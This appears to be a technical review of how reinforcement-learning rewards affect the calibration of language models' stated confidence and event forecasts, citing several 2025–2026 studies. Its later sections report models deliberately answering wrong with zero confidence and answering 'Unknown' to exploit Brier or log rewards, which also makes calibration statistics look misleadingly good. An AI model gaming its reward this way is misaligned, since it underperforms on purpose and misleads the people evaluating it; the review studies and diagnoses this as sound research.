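After the division, a yes pushes a narrow cluster of reports up about as hard as a no pushes it down. The net push is then proportional to *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, wherever the cluster is. It always points towards the more likely outcome and never balances out, which is why the artificial categories split at exactly one half. Without the division, a no pushes nine times as hard as a yes when the reports are at 0.9, so the two balance when 90% of the questions resolve yes.

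Dividing by the spread of the rewards makes a proper score behave like the absolute error |*p* − *y*|, which favours reports of 0 or 1. The push toward these extremes is weakest on questions whose true chance is near 0.5 (0.1 at a true chance of 0.55, compared with 0.9 at 0.95), so many forecasts on those questions may still be moderate after a short training run.

### Several outcomes, and forecasts that flatten

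Ye and colleagues extend the result to questions with any number of outcomes. If outcome *k* has a true chance *q<sub>k</sub>* and the rewards have a spread *σ<sub>k</sub>* when it happens, the target is

$$t_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)},$$

where *ε* is the small constant. The target equals the true chances only if the spreads are all equal. If the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads, the target is more extreme than the truth.

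Ye and colleagues warn that dividing by the spread of rewards can also flatten forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose the true chance of yes is 0.7, and nine out of ten rollouts give 0.7 while the other gives 0.01. Under the log score, the outlier makes the spread of rewards much larger after a yes than after a no, and the target falls to about 0.40. As training removes such outliers, the spreads change and the target rises above 0.7. When forecasts on a yes-or-no question are tightly clustered, normalization pushes them towards the likelier outcome, so any flattening is temporary. The calculation doesn't rule out lasting flattening when there are several outcomes or the forecasts stay widely spread.

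The formula assumes a large group of rollouts that all have the same evidence. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, each rollout did its own searches, so the experiment goes beyond the case the formula covers. They trained GLM-4.5-Air four times, with the Brier reward and with the log reward, each with and without the division. They then tested the models on 797 combinations of question and forecast date from 230 events, with four forecasts for each combination. The Brier score here adds up the errors over all outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, and an unusable answer scores 2, the worst possible.

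| | Brier reward, with division | Brier reward, without | Log reward, with division | Log reward, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable answers out of 3,188 | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score | 2.005 | 1.515 | 2.127 | 1.542 |

In the main evaluation, the untrained model scored 0.731, and assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore seems to have made the forecasts worse, and about as bad as equal probabilities.

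The log-reward pair is the better comparison of probabilities because unusable answers are about equally rare in both models, so nearly all of the difference comes from the probabilities. With the Brier reward, the 121 unusable answers account for roughly half of the difference between the two models.

Ye and colleagues also compared each pair only on forecasts where both models gave a usable answer. The division still worsened both scores significantly, and the damage grew as training went on. It didn't significantly change how often the model's favourite outcome happened. A Murphy decomposition attributed most of the loss to reliability and little to resolution. The models trained with the division also gave higher probabilities to their favourite outcome and spread less over the others, so in these runs the distortion made forecasts more extreme. The confidence intervals reflect the choice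 of test questions but not the variation between training runs, though two runs with different rewards gave consistent results.

### From more extreme forecasts to a faulty optimizer

A developer who sees forecasts become more extreme during training might suspect the division. The suspicion is justified if four premises hold:

1. The share of extreme reports rose on the same questions, with the same prompt and the same way of combining samples.
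2. The extreme reports are wrong more often than their probabilities imply.
3. The untrained model did not already have this fault to the same degree.
4. Nothing else in the training explains it, such as a floor under the log score, a bonus for correct answers or repeated passes over the same questions.

The first premise would also hold if the model had learned more, which is the rival explanation. Suppose the accurate forecaster learns to split its group at 0.8 into questions with chances of 0.62 and 0.98, and its group at 0.2 into questions with chances of 0.02 and 0.38. The table compares the effects of this learning with the effects of becoming the exaggerating forecaster.

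| | Extreme reports | Errors among them | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecaster at the start | 0% | none given | 0.788 | 0.178 |
| After learning more | 40% | 2% | 0.846 | 0.152 |
| After exaggeration | 80% | 20% | 0.788 | 0.204 |

A model can also become overconfident while getting better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. AUROC then rises even though the model's extreme forecasts are wrong more often than their stated probabilities imply, so a rise in AUROC doesn't rule out the optimizer as a cause of the overconfidence.

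Testing the fourth premise requires a second training run that differs only in the division. Bereket and Leskovec ran one, as did Ye and colleagues. The CRISPR model went through its training data 16 times, which might have encouraged false certainty, but the models that stayed calibrated also went through their data 16 times.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reported the same symptom on event questions a few months before the cause was clear. A 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions, with four rollouts per question and the Brier reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. According to the paper, the division erases the difference between the small gain for being confident and right and the large penalty for being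 confident and wrong. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the factor of nine at a report of 0.9 disappears.

These shares establish the first premise but not the second, because the study doesn't report how often the extreme forecasts were wrong. Its test questions include whether London's highest temperature on a certain day would fall within a two-degree range. Near-certainty is reasonable for many questions of that kind, so the 7.9% could even be too low. The written reasoning does suggest false certainty in some cases. In one answer, the model gave a probability of 1 but added that this held unless it was missing something.

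In that study, some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence when training used neither the division nor other safeguards. A later run on 110,000 questions added penalties for garbled text and missing explanations, and 13.1% of its forecasts were in the two outer ranges. According to the study, leaving out the division is safer with the Brier score than with an unlimited reward because the Brier score limits how much rewards can differ.

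### Runs that might not fit

*FutureWorld* seems to be a counterexample. It trained three small models with GRPO and the Brier reward, using four rollouts per question, and their ECE fell gradually over eight days. It cites the original version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and mentions no change to it. But it doesn't explicitly say that it kept the division, so the result is inconclusive.

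Even if the division stayed in, a falling ECE would be compatible with the calculation. The cautious forecaster states 0.4 and 0.6 where the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8. A steady push towards the likelier outcome would move its forecasts through 0.2 and 0.8 on the way to 0 and 1, so its ECE would fall from 0.16 to 0 before rising again. The training was also short, with roughly 2,600 usable questions over the eight days. *FutureWorld* used 500 questions a day but had to discard about a third of them because it couldn't retrieve the outcome in time. The slope of the reliability curve at each checkpoint would be more informative than the ECE, because a slope that falls steadily and passes below 1 would point to the division.

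Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, still divided rewards by their spread but mostly trained on market prices instead of outcomes. Training on prices should remove the reweighting. If the market price is 0.7, a rollout's reward depends only on how close its forecast is to 0.7, so the spread doesn't depend on whether the event happens. Dividing every reward on the question by the same number leaves 0.7 as the best forecast.

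Some distortion can remain if the model can't distinguish questions with different prices. By the same first-order calculation, the division then moves its forecasts from the mean of those prices towards their median. (Outcomes are the extreme case, since the median of a set of outcomes that are 70% yes is a yes.)

The results agree with this prediction but are a weak test of it. Average cross-entropy with the market prices (lower is better) fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and from about 1.0 to between 0.3 and 0.4 for two larger ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62. Levy doesn't report a calibration curve or the share of extreme forecasts for the trained models. If the prices averaged 15%, always stating 15% would also score 0.42, so part of the improvement could come from learning the base rate.

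When Levy trained on actual outcomes, the models came to state 50% for every question, the opposite of a collapse to the extremes. This is consistent with the calculation if the models couldn't tell the questions apart and about half the questions resolved yes, because the net push on the forecasts is then zero. Once every rollout states 50%, all rewards in a group are equal and training stops changing the forecasts. But if far fewer than half the questions resolved yes, the calculation predicts a drift towards 0, and the result would be evidence against it. The thesis doesn't give the share of questions that resolved yes.

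Levy attributed the failure to the randomness of outcomes, partly because of an experiment with school arithmetic. The experiment treated answers between 25 and 75 as percentage probabilities and rewarded a small model for coming close to either the correct answer or a random target, which was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The model gave the correct answer 75% of the time when the targets were the correct answers and about 65% of the time when they were random, no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its replies (about 67.5%).

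The division was active here too, and with random targets it would pull a correct answer of 70 towards 84 and beyond, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of noise. In a note dated October 2026, Levy acknowledges that keeping the division weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 110,000 questions without the division, which improved the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192. The largest model Levy trained on outcomes was the same size, so noisy outcomes alone don't prevent a model of that size from learning to forecast.

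## Confidence in the model's own answers before and after training

Training can change both the probability a model states that its own answers are right and how often they are right. If a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly at one checkpoint and 550 at a later one, its average stated probability would have to rise from 40% to 55% to match its accuracy at both.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
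|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 55% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 85% |
| Mean gap | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Wrong answers | 600 | 450 |
| Wrong answers implied by its confidence | 400 | 150 |

The later checkpoint makes 450 errors, 150 fewer than the earlier one. But a user who trusts its confidence would expect only 150 errors, so it makes 300 more than expected, compared with 200 more for the earlier checkpoint. Confidence rose by 25 points and accuracy by only 15, which widened the gap between them by 10 points.

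An evaluator can hold accuracy fixed by having both checkpoints rate the same stored answers. If the later checkpoint also gives a mean confidence of 85% to the earlier one's answers, of which only 40% are right, its judgment of answers has become worse. Rating stored answers is a slightly different task, since a model may judge an answer differently when it hasn't just written it.

### The GPT-4 plots

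OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known before-and-after comparison, two plots of accuracy against confidence on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pre-trained model and 0.074 after post-training. Many people have cited the plots as evidence that post-training worsens calibration.

The confidence in those plots is the token probability of the answer letters A to D, so the plots don't show what GPT-4 would have said if asked how sure it was. Post-training could have made GPT-4's token probabilities less calibrated without harming the calibration of its stated confidence as much, which would fit the comparison of the two that Tian and colleagues published later in 2023.

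### Rewarding correct answers

Much recent training of reasoning models uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p*, whatever confidence the model states. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model states 99% confidence or 20%. Admitting ignorance also earns 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

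This reward doesn't favour high confidence either. Once the answer is fixed, every value of *c* earns the same reward, so on average the updates don't favour any value. But the model's confidence can still shift by chance. If 99% happens to accompany more of the right answers in one batch, the update makes 99% a little more likely, and there is no penalty for false certainty to reverse the change.

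Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the correctness reward. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (c-y)^2.$$

The expected Brier score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, stating a confidence of *p* gives the highest average reward, *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

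The reward needs a correctness term because a model that rates its own answers can get a perfect Brier score by answering wrong on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. Developers can train a model that forecasts events with the Brier score alone, because the model can't influence the outcome. The table compares answering wrong on purpose with an honest attempt under five rewards.

| Reward | Deliberately wrong, *c* = 0 | Honest, *p* = 0.1 | Honest, *p* = 0.3 | Honest, *p* = 0.6 | Honest, *p* = 0.9 |
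|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Brier only | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 2 × correctness + Brier | 0 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 1.71 |

If the Brier term is doubled, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than deliberate failure only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues' reward weights correctness and the Brier term equally, which is the most weight the Brier term can have without making deliberate failure worthwhile. They prove that other bounded proper scores can work in the same way, while the unbounded log score can reward wrong answers.

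A higher combined reward doesn't guarantee better confidence. If each checkpoint in the opening example gave every answer its mean confidence, the average reward would rise from 0.12 to 0.21 even though the mean gap widened.

### Damani and colleagues' experiments

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that some answers warranted more doubt than others. They trained one version of the model for correctness only and another with the combined reward, then tested both on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

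| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Other datasets, untrained | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Other datasets, correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other datasets, combined reward | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

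The figures imply that the model trained for correctness stated close to 100% on almost every answer. A model that always states 100% and is right 63% of the time has a Brier score and an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, which are the published values. The same calculation gives 0.46 for the other datasets, which also matches the published results. The untrained model's mean confidence was at most about 93% on either set, because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE.

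Confidence therefore rose in both settings, but the ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, which more than offset the higher confidence. On the other datasets accuracy hardly changed, so the higher confidence raised the ECE. The paper's abstract says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. The ECE supports this only on the other datasets, though on HotpotQA the AUROC also fell to the level of guessing.

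The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and reduced the ECE to 0.03. Much of the improvement in calibration could come from learning the base rate. Always stating 62.1% would give a Brier score of 0.235, which accounts for more than four fifths of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21. The model also learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69. On the other datasets, its AUROC was about the same but its ECE was 0.21, so it ranked its answers about as well, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely.

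Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. It did nearly as well on HotpotQA, the training dataset, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. It did worse on the other datasets, with an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58.

The correctness-trained model also retained some information about its errors. The average token probability of its HotpotQA answers had an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. The token probabilities were far too high (their ECE was 0.36), but they still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. One reason for the difference may be that Damani and colleagues asked this model to state its confidence only in the evaluation, not during training.

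### One confidence for every answer

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, its ECE equals the size of its mean gap. Both then change with the model's accuracy, even if its confidence stays the same.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on the mathematics dataset BigMath, without group standardization, and compared many reward functions. The model had to state its confidence during training even when the reward did not depend on it.

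| | Before reinforcement learning | Correctness reward | Correctness + Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.0% | 67.4% | 66.8% |
| Mean confidence | 95.2% | 99.1% | 69.2% |
| Mean gap | +0.70 | +0.32 | +0.02 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

After training with the correctness reward, the model was more confident, and its confidence was an even poorer guide to which answers were right. The mean gap still shrank by more than half, which could be mistaken for a large improvement in calibration.

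The starting accuracy also depends on the prompt. The original model scored 25.3% when it had to answer in JSON and 56.4% when it had to answer in XML, with a mean confidence of about 95% in both. With the XML score as the baseline, training reduced the mean gap only from 0.38 to 0.32.

The gap reveals little about a model with nearly constant confidence, because it varies with the difficulty of the questions. After training with the correctness reward, the gap was +0.04 on easy questions, +0.24 on medium ones and +0.66 on hard ones, so an evaluator who used only the easy questions would have judged the model well calibrated.

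The histogram of stated confidence shows such a collapse, because almost all answers fall into one bar. The mean of 99.1% alone implies that at least 82% of the answers had a confidence of 95% or more. A calibrated model with this accuracy could have that much confidence in at most 71% of its answers.

Interpreting a model's stated confidence requires both the histogram and AUROC. A single filled bar can come from a model that always states the same confidence, or from one that states 98% for answers less likely to be correct and 99% for answers more likely to be correct. The second model can have a high AUROC, and recalibration could then make its confidence useful. An AUROC near 0.5 can come from constant confidence or from confidence that varies at random, which the histogram can help distinguish.

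Tan and colleagues' model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of only 0.02, but it was underconfident on easy questions (a gap of −0.09) and overconfident on hard ones (+0.19). Part of this pattern is unavoidable because the difficulty labels come from how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved each question. A model that can't fully recognize these differences in difficulty from the question and its own work will be underconfident on the easy group and overconfident on the hard one.

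### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Tan and colleagues also tested whether models learn to fail on purpose when the reward favours it, which they call confidence reward hacking. They define a reward as safe if a calibrated model never earns less on average when its chance of being right goes up. Two of the five rewards in the table do not meet this definition: the Brier score alone and the version with a doubled Brier term.

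Training with the Brier or log score alone reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all four datasets. The less extreme cases were harder to predict. This table gives accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The "easy" questions kept both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and the "hard" ones lost both.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
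| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative loss was largest on the hard questions, as expected if the model gives up where its chance of success is low. The log score reduced accuracy more, which also fits the theory, because under that reward an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than deliberate failure only when the chance of being right is above 65%. The same two rewards had little effect on BigMath, where doubling the Brier term left accuracy almost unchanged, but they reduced accuracy to nearly zero on DeepMath-103K, a harder mathematics dataset. Testing on one dataset may therefore not reveal the harm done by a reward that permits deliberate failure.

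Calibration statistics alone can't detect this failure, because a model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) while getting almost every answer wrong. On DeepMath-103K, the model trained with the doubled Brier term had an ECE of 0.005 and an accuracy of 0.02%. The model trained with the safe combined reward had a higher ECE, 0.047, but an accuracy of 40.6%.

Even among safe rewards, the choice can affect confidence. Tan and colleagues designed several that all favour the true probability but penalize errors on either side of it differently. One penalizes overconfidence so weakly that it is nearly the same as the correctness reward, and after training on BigMath the gap was still +0.18. Another, which penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, gave a gap of −0.04. In theory both models should end up calibrated, but a strictly proper reward didn't guarantee that after 500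 training steps. The rewards between these extremes gave gaps within a few points of each other, too close to rank reliably.

### OpenForecaster and the answer "Unknown"

A reward can be safe by this definition and still provide little incentive to improve on hard questions. Under the equal-weight reward, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under the correctness reward. A model that answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 on such questions loses almost no expected reward.

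Chandak, Goel and colleagues found this behaviour while developing their forecasting model OpenForecaster8B (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025). They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles about events up to April 2025. A later question, generated the same way, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model must give an answer and the probability that the answer is right, so its stated confidence is about its own answer even though the question is about an event.

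The paper compares three rewards on 207 validation questions. The one it calls "Brier only" is actually the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, which also includes correctness.

- Rewarding only accuracy led to a negative average on this combined score, worse than stating a confidence of 0 every time. A model with constant confidence gets a negative average only if its confidence is more than twice its accuracy, which suggests severe overconfidence.
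- The combined reward improved calibration and accuracy, but the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 in about 40% of samples.
- Adding a second correctness term reduced such answers to about 4%. Accuracy improved further, and the combined score on the validation questions stayed equal.

The extra term changes the expected reward from *p*² to *p* + *p*², so raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% now adds 0.0575, nearly eight times as much as before. The extra term doesn't change the best confidence to state. Doubling the correctness term is equivalent to halving the weight of the Brier term, which moves the reward away from the point where failing deliberately would start to earn more than trying to succeed.

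Answers of "Unknown" can also make the statistics misleadingly good. They are always wrong and have a confidence near 0, so they add almost nothing to the ECE. If 40% of answers are "Unknown", the overall ECE is only about 60% of the ECE for real attempts. AUROC rises too. If half of the wrong answers are "Unknown" and the AUROC among real attempts is 0.60, the overall AUROC is 0.80. Evaluators should therefore report the share of "Unknown" answers and calculate both statistics without them.

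The final model, trained with the extra correctness term, had a better combined score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 held-out questions. Chandak and colleagues also report better calibration on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, so the improvement wasn't limited to questions like those in training.

### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent can also state how likely it is to complete a task it has only begun. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carries out household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld. After choosing each action, it states the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Training rewards each report using the Brier score against the final outcome, and also rewards success.

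Before training, the agent completed 20.1% of attempts. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts, but the agent's mean confidence was 47.5%. Four versions of the training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with almost no change in the success rate. A control trained without the Brier term had an ECE of 0.43.

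Hathidara acknowledges that the agents could have achieved much of this by learning the base rate. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The evidence for better discrimination comes from the first three steps of each attempt, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agents mainly improved at recognizing which tasks they would fail. On ALFWorld, they did not detectably improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

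Two of the four versions add a spread term to the reward, intended to keep confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1:

$$1-(c-y)^2 + w\cdot 4c(1-c), \qquad w = 0.10.$$

The added term is largest at *c* = 0.5 and zero at both ends of the scale. With it, the reward is no longer proper. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives the best report for a true chance *p*:

$$c = \frac{p+2w}{1+4w} = \frac{p+0.2}{1.4}.$$

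With the spread term added to the ordinary Brier reward, an agent certain to fail should state 14%, and one certain to succeed should state 86%. At a base rate of 5%, the formula predicts a mean confidence of about 18%. The run with this reward ended at 16%, with an ECE of 0.115. The two versions that instead rewarded distance from the group's mean confidence ended at about 8%, with an ECE near 0.05, so the spread term may have caused much of the remaining miscalibration. The formula fits less well for the first three steps, where it predicts about 28% but the agent stated 19%.

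At the optimum, no report can be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.95, whether or not the agent knows anything about its chances. So the share of extreme reports would fall to zero even if the original fault remained. An agent that followed the formula exactly would lose no information, because an evaluator could recover *p* as 1.4*c* − 0.2, but a real agent may not follow it.

The study's offline experiments, on recorded attempts, tested the spread term more directly. Apart from that term, the reward depended only on the order of the reports, so nothing else in it could correct overconfidence. The spread term made high confidence less common but hardly more accurate.

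| | Without spread term | With weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports at 0.8 or above | 39% | 29% |
| Mean confidence of those reports | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Success rate behind them | 33% | 37% |
| Share of reports from 0.2 to below 0.8 | 60% | 70% |
| Mean confidence of those reports | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Success rate behind them | 20% | 22% |

Confident reports that turned out wrong fell from about 26% of all reports to 18%. But the remaining reports at 0.8 or above were still almost 50 points too high, and those in the middle range were nearly 40 points too high. As the term's weight increased across a series of runs, the share of reports at 0.8 or above fell from 34% to 8%, and AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56. In these runs, the term removed many of the reports that would have revealed the overconfidence but did not correct it, and with large weights the reports also distinguished right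 answers from wrong ones less well.

The study doesn't show whether the spread term was necessary with the Brier reward, because none of the live training runs used the Brier reward without an added term. An evaluator can check for a hidden fault by comparing the mean confidence of the most confident tenth of reports with their success rate. This group is chosen by rank, so it still contains reports when the confidence scale is compressed.

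### Frontier models in 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions, reports models' calibration error as well as their accuracy. When it appeared in January 2025, the leading models answered fewer than 10% of its questions correctly and had calibration errors above 70%. These numbers overstate how overconfident the models were on ordinary questions, because the benchmark excluded questions that leading models could answer.

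Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% confidence on every question in a large set and gets 60% of them right. If we keep only the questions it got wrong, its accuracy is zero and its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.60. The effect is weaker for newer models that were not used to select the questions, but it remains to the extent that they fail on the same ones. Higher accuracy alone can also lower the calibration error on this benchmark.

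The six models that Dai and Wang tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also overconfident at the value they stated most often. *ConfidenceBench* showed that a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Developers have since released newer models, and anyone who wants to rely on the stated confidence of one of them should test that model on questions like those it will answer.
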